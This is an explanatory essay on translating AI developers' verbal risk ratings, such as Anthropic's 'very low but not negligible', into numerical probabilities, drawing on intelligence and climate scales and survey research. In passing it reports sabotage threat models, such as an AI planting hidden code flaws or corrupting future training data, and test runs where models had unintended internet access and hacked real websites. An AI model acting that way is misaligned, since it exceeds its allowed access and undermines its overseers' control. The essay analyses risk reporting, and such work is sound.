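# Translating verbal risk judgments in AI safety documents into numerical probabilities

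## What a translation from words to numbers has to settle

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish assessments of whether those systems could cause serious harm, and they mostly state the likelihood in words or phrases such as "unlikely" or "very low". These are probability words, which intelligence analysts call words of estimative probability. Readers who want to compare risks, write a rule or build a forecast need numbers, so they translate each probability word into a percentage or a range. People and language models both do this, often as if it were just part of reading.

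The *Risk Report* published in February 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, rates the risk of sabotage by its AI as "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means only that an AI model working inside an organisation uses its access to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. A reader could reasonably translate the rating as 1% or as 1 in 10,000, and nothing in the phrase itself favours either number, although they differ by a factor of 100.

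Such phrases appear in several kinds of document. A system card, or model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, behaviour and safeguards. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a limit. Under that policy, Anthropic also issues a risk report every three to six months, which covers its models together and weighs the safeguards along with the models' abilities. The report ends in a risk rating, the developer's overall verbal verdict on a danger. A red-team report describes what happened when testers deliberately tried to get round a system's safeguards. Developers often publish red-team results in a system card. In its June 2026 card for the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic summed up such results by calling its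 cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break, without specifying who is attacking or for how long.

### Event, period, condition and quantity

Before assigning a number, the translator must settle the event, the period, the condition under which the estimate holds, and whether the word describes a probability or an expected harm. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence better known as ICD 203, similarly requires US intelligence analysts to address the "likelihood, timing, and nature of the outcome".

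A translation has to settle which event the probability refers to. Anthropic's verdict concerns catastrophic outcomes "substantially enabled by Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions", where misaligned means contrary to what the people in charge of the model intend. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It expressly declines to borrow a definition from any statute, so the term has no threshold in deaths or dollars. Other Anthropic documents word the event differently. A separate report on the same model refers to autonomous actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes", and the Responsible Scaling Policy refers to sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe".

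These are close cousins, but they leave a real ambiguity about whether the event is the sabotage or the catastrophe. Anthropic analysed eight pathways to disaster, among them planting hidden flaws in code and corrupting the training data of future models, and it noted that none of the eight directly causes mass casualties. Each creates the conditions for something worse. Some invented figures show how much hangs on this. Say the chance of successful sabotage is 1%, and say successful sabotage would lift the chance of a global catastrophe from 2% to 3%. (A proportional rise of 50% or more is Anthropic's own example of a "very large increase".) Then the probability of sabotage is 1%, while the extra probability of catastrophe that comes from sabotage is

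0.01 × (0.03 − 0.02) = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

So the two numbers that seemed to be rival readings of one phrase can both be right, about different events.

The sentence that gives the rating specifies no time period beyond the word "currently". A reader might take the rating to apply until the next risk report, or for as long as anyone uses Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage makes the period harder to settle than usual because the act and the harm can be years apart. For example, a flaw planted this spring might matter only when a later model finds it. A translator who writes "0.1%" needs to state the period because the chance of harm adds up over time. If the chance is 0.1% in every six months, independent of what happened in earlier half-years, then the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, which is roughly 20 times as high.

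A translator has to settle whether the estimate assumes the behaviour of one model, one company, or a whole industry acting alike. The rating names one model, though Anthropic presents the document as an assessment of its activities as a whole. Anthropic also distinguishes "marginal" risk, which its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, from "absolute" risk, which the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. It holds that the same phrase fits both, which may well be true, but a single number is unlikely to. If five such developers each had an independent 0.1% chance of causing the harm, the industry-wide chance would be close to 0.5%. "Very low" could describe either figure, so a translator can't work out from the phrase which one is meant. The estimate also depends on which safeguards are assumed. Anthropic's policy defines absolute risk as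 what remains after its mitigations, so a reader who imagines the model running without monitoring is estimating a different risk.

Finally, a translation has to settle whether "risk" means the probability of a harm or the expected harm, which is that probability multiplied by the harm's size. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, advise climate scientists that "risk is a function of probability and consequence". In that sense, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected 8,000 deaths, which few would call negligible, whereas the same chance of losing a laptop is negligible. The second half of Anthropic's phrase could therefore reflect the size of the harm more than its likelihood.

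The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic meant risk as probability or as expected harm. Anthropic discusses the magnitude and likelihood of sabotage under separate headings before giving an "overall assessment of risk", which suggests that the assessment combines the two. A footnote also uses expected harm explicitly, reasoning that if AI models made a global catastrophe 1.5 times as likely, the expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe risks themselves. But nearly all the argument under the overall assessment is about why each pathway is improbable. The probability reading therefore seems more likely to be correct, though the evidence is not conclusive.

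Translators who skip these steps end up with contradictions that may not exist. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 AI experts, the panel put the probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's "very low". The experts were judging whole areas of risk on current trajectories over five years, while Anthropic was judging what one model's misaligned actions would enable, with safeguards in place and no stated period. Both judgments could be right, or both could be badly wrong, and the two statements alone don't show which.

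### What the author meant, what readers hear, what the translator believes

Even with all four things fixed, a phrase can be translated into three different numbers: the one the author had in mind, the one a typical reader takes the phrase to mean, and the translator's own estimate of the danger.

Suppose that Anthropic's staff meant 0.2% by "very low", that a typical reader takes the phrase to mean 5%, and that the translator, who follows AI closely, thinks the true figure is 2%. None of them is mistaken, because they are answering different questions, each of which needs different evidence. We can find out what the author meant by asking the author or looking for definitions in the text, what readers understand by surveying them, and how large the danger is by researching AI systems. The translator makes a mistake only by reporting 2% as the meaning of the phrase. Translator contamination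 is the part of a translated number that comes from the translator's own beliefs or knowledge rather than from what the author meant. It is hard for others to detect because the number alone doesn't show how the translator arrived at it.

An outside review of the sabotage rating shows how easily readers bring their own evidence into a translation. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and repeated "very low but not negligible" word for word, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Using that evidence was appropriate because METR's job was to judge the danger. But Anthropic chose its words in February, while that track record was still accumulating, so the record is not evidence of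 what Anthropic meant. The two organisations may also have used the same words for different probabilities, such as 0.1% for Anthropic and 2% for METR.

There may also never have been a single number behind the phrase. A document like a risk report has many authors, who can agree on a phrase without agreeing on a probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on an expressed view and grow overconfident in it, and they suggest that each author write down an individual assessment before the discussion begins. If a team has done this, a translator could in principle recover a spread of numbers. Otherwise, the translator may need to give a wide range or ask the authors what they meant.

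A translation can be faithful to what the author meant even if the author is very badly calibrated. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about one in ten of the things they call 10% likely should come true. Nobody can check calibration directly for catastrophes that have never happened, which makes it tempting for translators to "correct" the author's figure with their own.

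### Three fixed scales

A fixed scale is a published table that assigns each probability word a numerical range, so that readers take the word to mean the number the author intended. Three official scales come up most often as candidates for AI. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the scale for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. ICD 203 contains the scale for American intelligence analysis. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the British scale, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) Probability Yardstick.

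| | Climate: Mastrandrea and colleagues | US intelligence: ODNI | UK intelligence: UK government |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | 0–33% | 20–45% | about 25–35% |
| "Very unlikely" (UK: "highly unlikely") | 0–10% | 5–20% | about 10–20% |
| Lowest term | "exceptionally unlikely", 0–1% | "almost no chance" or "remote", 1–5% | "remote chance", above 0 to about 5% |
| How the low ranges fit together | nested, with "fuzzy" edges | end to end | gaps between them |

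The scales differ in structure as well as in their figures. On the IPCC scale, "unlikely" extends down to 0%, mirroring "likely", which covers 66% to 100%, so a 3% event is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". On the American scale, "very unlikely" excludes anything below 5%, so the same event is described as "almost no chance". A 40% event is "unlikely" on the American scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British scale, and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale. The British scale has no term for a 7% probability, which falls in the gap between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely".

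The first difficulty in placing "very low but not negligible" on these scales is that none of them includes "very low" as a term of likelihood. The IPCC uses "very low" on a separate scale of confidence, which grades how sound a finding is, and Mastrandrea and colleagues state that readers should not interpret confidence as a probability. UK government analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, separately from the yardstick. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Anthropic's rating for novel chemical and biological weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", would seem to conflict with that rule. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, records the criticism that IPCC authors applied their framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

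A translator can get round the missing term by treating "very low" as "very unlikely", which is already one translation on top of another. The result is then 0–10%, 5–20% or about 10–20%, depending on the table. The only figure that all three ranges share is roughly 10%, and a one-in-ten chance of global catastrophe would be a startling thing for a company to call very low. More basically, a fixed scale binds only the authors who adopt it. The UK government tells its own analysts to use the yardstick and to explain any other probability wording. That instruction does not reach an AI developer, so a range from the yardstick reveals what Anthropic meant only if Anthropic wrote with the yardstick in mind. (Whether readers follow such tables even when an author does adopt one is a matter for experiment.)

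The scales have a more serious limit for AI below 1%, where many judgments about catastrophe belong. Chances of 1 in 200, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million are all "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale and all a "remote chance" on the British yardstick, which also uses that term for 4%. The American scale stops at 1% and has no term for any of them. Yet for a harm of a given size, the expected harm at 1 in 200 is 5,000 times that at 1 in a million. Someone deciding whether to release a model that might contribute to a global catastrophe needs to distinguish between such chances. The scales were built for work that seldom requires this, since an analyst advising on whether a government will fall rarely needs to separate 0.5% from 0.005%.

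Anthropic's own risk ratings rose during 2026, but the increase might not show up on the scales. In April Anthropic judged the overall risk from a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August it had raised its rating of misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If the figures behind those words were, say, 0.05% in February, 0.2% in April and 0.8% in August, the risk would have risen sixteenfold while staying in the lowest band of the IPCC scale. Mastrandrea and colleagues offer IPCC authors a solution, which is to state a probability range instead of the term whenever they have enough information.

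## How AI safety documents state likelihood

AI developers publish many numbers about their models, such as test scores and user counts, but they seldom define the words they use for the likelihood of a catastrophe. Anthropic rated its own models often enough between October 2025 and November 2026 for readers to compare successive ratings. The comparison gives some idea of which risks the company considers higher, but very little idea of how large any of them is.

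### Anthropic's ratings from October 2025 to June 2026

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 as practice for a duty that company policy would impose only on more capable models. They judged the risk of misaligned actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes to be "very low, but not completely negligible". At the top of the same announcement they wrote "not fully negligible", so they evidently did not treat the qualifier as a fixed term. They chose the name "risk report" because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that Anthropic had achieved a level set in advance. A preset limit of, say, 1 in 1,000 per year would have given anyone translating the phrase into a number an upper bound to work from.

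The full pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) describes the state of risk in early summer 2025, using evidence mostly from before 20 August. These dates specify when the authors made their judgment, not the period in which the harm might occur.

METR (2025) reviewed the pilot and wrote that it agreed with Anthropic about the danger of a catastrophe through sabotage by Claude Opus 4 or its successor, Opus 4.1. But METR called this risk "low", while Anthropic had written "very low". Bowman and colleagues took this as an endorsement of their assessment. That is reasonable if "low" includes "very low", as "unlikely" includes "very unlikely" on the IPCC scale. On a scale like the American one, where the ranges don't overlap, the two organisations would have been disagreeing. Neither had adopted a scale, so a translator can't tell which reading is right, though METR's word "agree" favours the first.

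In February 2026 Anthropic extended the exercise to four dangers. It rated the risks from sabotage and from the production of known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research, where AI speeds up science enough to upset the balance of power or escape human control, "very low". Novel chemical and biological weapons got the highest rating, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Neither the summary table nor the four passages that explain the ratings give a number or range for any of the ratings. Anthropic applied all four ratings to both marginal and absolute risk.

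"Very low", "very low but not negligible" and "low" are hard to treat as an ascending scale, because Anthropic seems to have used "low" both as a specific rating and as a general term for anything reassuring. The summary states that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models", including the three that the table just above it rates as some form of "very low". The chapter on automated research also calls that risk "low for the time being", a few pages before rating it "very low". A translator who gave "low" and "very low" separate ranges would end up with two incompatible numbers for one risk in one document.

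Anthropic also described the likelihood of each danger in ordinary prose, and here its choice of words is revealing. A catastrophe from novel weapons would require a well-resourced team to attempt one, succeed in developing it, and then release it deliberately or by accident. Anthropic considered each step "plausible" and the whole sequence "highly unlikely". These judgments fit together easily. If each step had a 20% chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all three would be

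0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

A sequence described as "highly unlikely" still received the highest of the four ratings, probably because the ratings reflect more than probability. Anthropic expected novel weapons to cause far more damage than COVID-19, and it was unusually unsure about the whole subject. Either the size of the harm or the uncertainty could have raised the rating.

Anthropic may have based some of its verbal ratings on numbers. In a footnote on how it chooses which dangers to prioritise, it reported that it sometimes makes rough estimates of the total expected harm and at other times reasons informally. It did not publish the estimates or connect them to the ratings. For automated research, it wrote that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood", which suggests that a single figure for this danger would misrepresent what the company believed. The remark concerns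 the danger in general, including from future models that could do nearly all research themselves, so staff could still have agreed that the model they had in February was too weak to pose much risk.

The April 2026 rating of Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models", was the first to include a comparison. The comparison gives the direction of the change but not its size, so it would fit a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 0.1% to 0.9%. The event being rated also changed, from "catastrophic outcomes" in the February sentence to "significantly harmful outcomes" in the full April sentence, which is quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. If the new term covers a wider range of harms, some of the apparent increase could come from the definition. Anthropic's stated reasons suggest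 that the definition doesn't explain all of it, because Anthropic noted that Mythos Preview was much more capable than any earlier model and that people used it with more autonomy.

Anthropic revised this document within days but kept the rating of "very low". In the 7 April version, Anthropic believed that it needed to accelerate its work on safeguards to keep risks low and that it had an achievable path to doing so. In the 10 April version, it claimed an achievable path only to "significant improvement", and only for the alignment failures it had already identified in the model. A reader who translated "very low" into a number would have got the same result from both versions, although Anthropic had become less reassuring about the future.

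Two system cards from June show how easily these phrases can mislead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives the model "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Sonnet is a less powerful line than Mythos, so "higher" has a different baseline here than it did in April, and comparing the phrases can't show which model is riskier. In the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, alignment risk was "low" in the executive summary but "very low" in the body. Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June, so any earlier translation of it would have been based on a mistake. Seven weeks later, the company changed the same word in the opposite direction, this time deliberately.

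### Why "very low" became "low" in August

Anthropic gave the higher rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings in its next full risk report, published on 14 August 2026 and covering events up to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company cited the incidents in cybersecurity tests but also said that its own arguments "likely still support" the old rating of "very low". It chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

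Much of Anthropic's case assumes that its staff would notice if a model were behaving badly. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company failed to notice 141,006 test runs in which a model had unintended access to the open internet. In three of these incidents models hacked real websites, and Anthropic discovered the problem only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. These failures make the case look weaker, even if every step in it still seems correct.

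This kind of doubt can raise a probability without changing the argument's own conclusion. Take some invented figures. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if Anthropic's arguments are sound and 5% if they contain a serious flaw. Before the incidents, the company thinks there is a 2% chance of such a flaw, and afterwards it thinks there is a 10% chance. The overall probability of catastrophe goes from

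0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.2%

to

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% ≈ 0.6%.

The risk has tripled, but the arguments, judged by their own assumptions, still support 0.1%. On this reading, the writers are honestly reporting a higher probability when they say "low".

Another reading is that Anthropic's best estimate barely moved and it chose the higher word to leave a margin for error. In thezvi's paraphrase of the report, the arguments imply that the risk is very low, but the company assesses it as only low out of "an abundance of caution", which sounds more like a margin. thezvi, who is more sceptical of the arguments than Anthropic is, thinks the uncertainty alone would justify "low". The company's later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 fits either reading, since it rates the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low" and attributes the change to "our increased uncertainty".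 A rating that mixes likelihood with confidence is hard to translate into a number, because the same word could mean a higher best estimate or the same estimate held less firmly.

The Next Web concludes that Anthropic "raised the number to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence". Anthropic had raised a word, so this is a small example of the habit of reading words as numbers. The claim that there was no new evidence is also doubtful, because the incidents were new evidence, though mainly about how reliable Anthropic's tests and monitoring were. Staff hadn't clearly distinguished "low" from "very low" in February, but now they were arguing about the difference. Anthropic had a Claude model with access to internal messages review the draft, and the model's published review described the change as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

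The August report's "low" rating describes expected harm, whereas the February report was ambiguous about what its rating described. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's definition of the risk as "the expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm" from misaligned computations in the models it covers. Anthropic also broke the risk down into parts, but it rated those in words too, such as "somewhat low". To put a figure on "low", a translator still needs both a probability and a size of harm.

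Anthropic also corrected one of its February ratings. The Next Web reports that filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms, which generated about 133 million exchanges with the models. The February report had overlooked the platforms. Anthropic now rates the risk in February as "low", after originally publishing a form of "very low".

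The reasoning resembles that behind the misalignment rating. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the exchanges for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Most came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with a random sample of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but thinks that finding it indicates "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Like the track record that METR cited, the correction is evidence about the size of the danger, not about what the authors meant in February.

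It is less clear whether the automated research rating changed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that two ratings rose, those for misalignment and known weapons, and that automated research "stays at" low. But February's table rates automated research "very low", so if the August rating is "low", that rating rose too. The blogger may have been misled by the February passages that loosely call the risk low. Either way, Anthropic acknowledged that its confidence had dropped. In a passage that Axios quotes, the company explains that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

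Anthropic changed some of the events it was rating, as well as the ratings. In February, it judged that its models did not meet its threshold for novel weapons because they could not "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons. By August, the threshold required a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the company believed that its models might now give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Both reports therefore placed the models below the threshold, but the August verdict might well have been different under the February wording.

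In November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as "low", according to Help Net Security's report on the release. The August rating was also "low", though the underlying risk could have changed considerably between the two.

### What the numbers in these documents measure

Anthropic's February report contains dozens of figures, several with explicit limits, most of which are test-score thresholds. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on one internal set of AI research tasks would rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. The designer of the tasks chose that figure by judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the test no longer ruled this out, but Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "very low".

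Anthropic based its rating partly on a survey of 16 technical staff, none of whom believed that, with better tools, the model had more than a 50% probability of becoming a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. This is one of the few places where Anthropic attached both a probability and a period to a claim, but the claim is about what the model can do, and estimating the probability of a catastrophe from it would take several further steps. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support its rating.

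The biological tests have a similar gap. In one trial, people spent two days drafting a plan to acquire a bioweapon. Those with an unrestricted version of Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, while those with only the internet scored 25%. This improvement of about 2.5 times was slightly below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as a trigger for stronger safeguards. But on two sets of virology tasks, recent Claude models scored 0.89 and 0.91, above the corresponding trigger of 0.8. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to its most capable models because it could no longer comfortably rule out the need for them.

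The triggers help Anthropic decide which safeguards to use, but they don't define "very low". Anthropic gives good reasons why the test scores are hard to convert into risk. It is unsure how skilled the likely attackers are, and experts disagree about how much hands-on knowledge matters. Its tests also use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. To convert a score into a probability of catastrophe, a translator would have to estimate the effect of each of these, as well as how many people would attempt an attack.

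One passage, on universal jailbreaks, comes closer to defining a probability word numerically. These are techniques that get round a model's safeguards on almost any question in a given area. In an earlier analysis, Anthropic had expected highly effective, publicly known ones to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. In February it quoted that figure, noted that it knew of no such jailbreak in more than six months, and concluded that they were "rare". On the forecast alone, "rare" could have meant up to 20% of days, which is probably more than most readers would guess. The absence of known cases since then suggests a lower figure. The passage gives the number, the later evidence and the word together, which is more help than Anthropic provides with any of its overall ratings.

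### Other developers, and a document that defines its words

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its threshold for severe harm at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It also sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" levels. These levels describe what a model could enable someone to do, so reading "High" as a high probability of disaster would be a serious mistake.

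xAI went further with test scores in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. It aimed to keep its models from answering more than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. On MASK, a test of whether a model will state things it doesn't believe when under pressure, the limit was a dishonesty rate of 1 in 2. These limits are easy to check, which is a real advantage over "very low". But a 5% answer rate is a share of test questions, and it would be a mistake to read it as a 5% chance of an attack. If a determined attacker could simply rephrase a question 50 times, a 5% rate might offer little protection. If the 5% of answers were all vague or wrong, it might be perfectly adequate.

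The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body responsible for cyber defence, states likelihood in a more disciplined way. Its May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, uses the PHIA yardstick, which defines "almost certainly" as a probability of about 95% or more. The analysts use that term for their judgment that AI will continue to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient over the period given in the title. The predicted event is still somewhat loosely defined, because "more effective" has no minimum size and even a tiny improvement would count. The analysts also had an easier task than Anthropic's, because they were judging a trend that was already under way and the yardstick has a suitable term for that.

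The table lists these statements. The fourth column shows any date or period given with each statement, and the last column shows what kind of number, if any, accompanies it.

| Document | Phrase | Event | Date or period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, October 2025: Claude Opus 4 | "very low, but not completely negligible" | misaligned actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes | summer 2025 | none for likelihood |
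| Anthropic, February 2026: sabotage | "very low but not negligible" | catastrophic outcomes that misaligned actions substantially enable | "currently" | none for likelihood |
| Anthropic, February 2026: automated research | "very low" | a catastrophe from AI-driven research | none | test scores, including a 0.6 limit |
| Anthropic, February 2026: known weapons | "very low but not negligible" | the models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known weapons | "currently" | test scores, including a 2.8-times limit |
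| Anthropic, February 2026: novel weapons | "low", with "substantial uncertainty" | damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | "at the moment" | test scores |
| Anthropic, April 2026: Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" | significantly harmful outcomes that misaligned actions substantially enable | none in the rating | none in the rating |
| Anthropic, June 2026: Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "very low", corrected from "low" | "alignment risk" | none in the rating | none in the rating |
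| The Next Web on Anthropic's report, August 2026 | "low" | catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings | events to 15 July 2026 | none in the rating |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | "severe harm" | death, grave injury or economic damage | none | severity: thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| xAI's framework, August 2025 | no probability word | answers to restricted queries | none | test score: under 1 in 20 |
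| National Cyber Security Centre, May 2025 | "almost certainly" | AI makes parts of cyber intrusion more effective | to 2027 | likelihood: about 95% or more |

### A number and a word from the same person

Employees of these companies sometimes give probabilities in their own name. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. The Center for AI Safety reported both judgments in its newsletter. Hubinger knows Anthropic's risk ratings well because he was one of the two internal reviewers of the pilot report.

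The 10% estimate comes from a senior member of Anthropic, but it doesn't give a number for the company's "low" because the two judgments concern different events. The 10% covers whatever AI systems people build over ten years, most of which don't exist yet, while "low-risk" describes the models that exist now.

The two judgments can both be right if the danger grows with the models' abilities. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction is 0.1% in the first year and grows by half each year after that. By the tenth year the annual chance is 3.8%, and the chance over the whole decade is about 11%. A person who believed this could call the risk from today's models low and still put the chance of extinction by the mid-2030s above 10%.

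## Surveys of the numbers people attach to probability words

When a document gives a probability word without a number, a translator can at least consult surveys of the numbers people attach to that word. Researchers have run such surveys since the 1960s, mostly in psychology and medicine. The surveys are good evidence of what a typical reader understands by "unlikely" or "likely", but they contain very little about probabilities below 1%.

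### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls answering that he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

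Kent then asked the other board members the same question. Each had agreed to the wording with somewhat different odds in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. About twenty specialists had already worked on the draft, but their review probably didn't help because they checked the wording without comparing the numbers they had in mind. No attack came in 1951, but that doesn't show that the members with low odds were right, since an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five.

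Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to prevent this from happening again. They first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence in intelligence work could support. They then started from the numbers instead of the phrases and used only five levels.

| Kent's term | Probability | Implied range |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
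| "Probable" | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| "Chances about even" | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| "Probably not" | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| "Almost certainly not" | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

The scale has no term for a 15% chance, or for anything between 0% and 2%. Kent wrote the essay to make usage consistent, but even he departed from the scale in small ways. He lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which would put it at about 30%, but he also tells readers that "unlikely" means about one in four. In an example about whether Castro would shoot down an American spy plane, he uses "almost certain" not to happen to mean a chance of 5% or less, although his table allows up to 12%.

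Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought attaching odds to words gave language a bogus precision. He gave up on printing the chart in every estimate and settled for nagging his associates. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark, another CIA author, surveyed how people there understood such terms. He reports general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about the rest.

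### How researchers collect the numbers

The simplest method is to ask people for one number per phrase. *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities* (Lichtenstein and Newman, 1967) did this with 188 people and 41 phrases. "Quite likely" came out at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%.

A single number doesn't show the range of probabilities a reader thinks a word could mean, so some researchers ask for a range. For *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what the writers meant by the probability word in each. Participants gave a lowest, a best and a highest estimate. Most then did the same for words shown without a sentence.

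The most detailed method produces a membership function, which grades how well a word fits each probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Researchers can ask people for these grades directly, but Wintle and colleagues constructed them from the three estimates. Take a reader who gives 10%, 25% and 40% for "unlikely". The function is 0 at 10%, rises in a straight line to 1 at 25%, and falls back to 0 at 40%. At 15% it is

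(15 − 10) / (25 − 10) ≈ 0.33,

so 15% is a poor fit for this reader's "unlikely". For a second reader, who gives 0%, 10% and 30%, the fit at 15% is (30 − 15) / (30 − 10) = 0.75. The average of the two is 0.54. Repeating this for all readers at every fifth percentage point gives a curve for the whole group. The boundary between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" is the probability at which their two curves cross.

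Different survey methods seem to give similar results. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz asked people for the best number for each word, then for the range of acceptable numbers, and finally for the words that suited a given number. The three sets of results agreed closely. The last method used only multiples of 5%, from 5% to 95%, so the results don't show whether all three methods agree for tiny probabilities.

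### What the averages are

Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, brought together 20 studies of 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. The studies asked the question in different ways, but the average probability people assigned to most expressions varied only modestly between studies.

The science writers' answers came from a separate survey. Mosteller and Youtz (2006) deposited the data as *Numerical Meanings of Probabilistic Expressions*, which records answers from 238 of the 637 members of a professional association, a response rate of 37%. Half the writers saw each group of phrases in order from high probability to low, and the other half saw the reverse, to check whether the order affected the answers. The writers also had to guess the highest and lowest numbers that their readers would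 attach to each phrase.

Mosteller and Youtz found that adding "very", or a negative such as "un-", to a probability word roughly halves its distance from the relevant end of the scale. If "unlikely" means 22%, then "very unlikely" means about 11%.

A more recent meta-analysis, *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022), combined 21 studies published between 1967 and 2018, with samples of 11 to 683 people, and calculated averages for 35 expressions. For 29 of the 35, results differed between studies by more than chance would explain. This may be consistent with the "modest" variation reported in the earlier review, because a statistically significant difference can be only a few percentage points. But some of the studies asked about words in isolation and others about medical cases, and Vogel and colleagues warn that the setting can change the number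 people give.

"Possible" has a less stable meaning than the other common words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses the 1990 review as a human benchmark and gives its average for "possible" as about 37%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) draws on that review and a later study, and gives an average of 42% with a range from 17% to 89%.

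The table gives figures for the words that matter most in safety documents. The standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically lie from the average.

| Word | Average | Differences between individuals |
|---|---|---|
| "Very unlikely" | about 11%, if the halving rule holds | standard deviation of 21 points (Wintle and colleagues) |
| "Unlikely" | 22% alone, 29% in sentences (Wintle and colleagues) | standard deviation of 21 points (Wintle and colleagues) |
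| "Possible" | 37% (Petridis and colleagues) or 42% (Ulmer and colleagues) | 17% to 89% (Ulmer and colleagues) |
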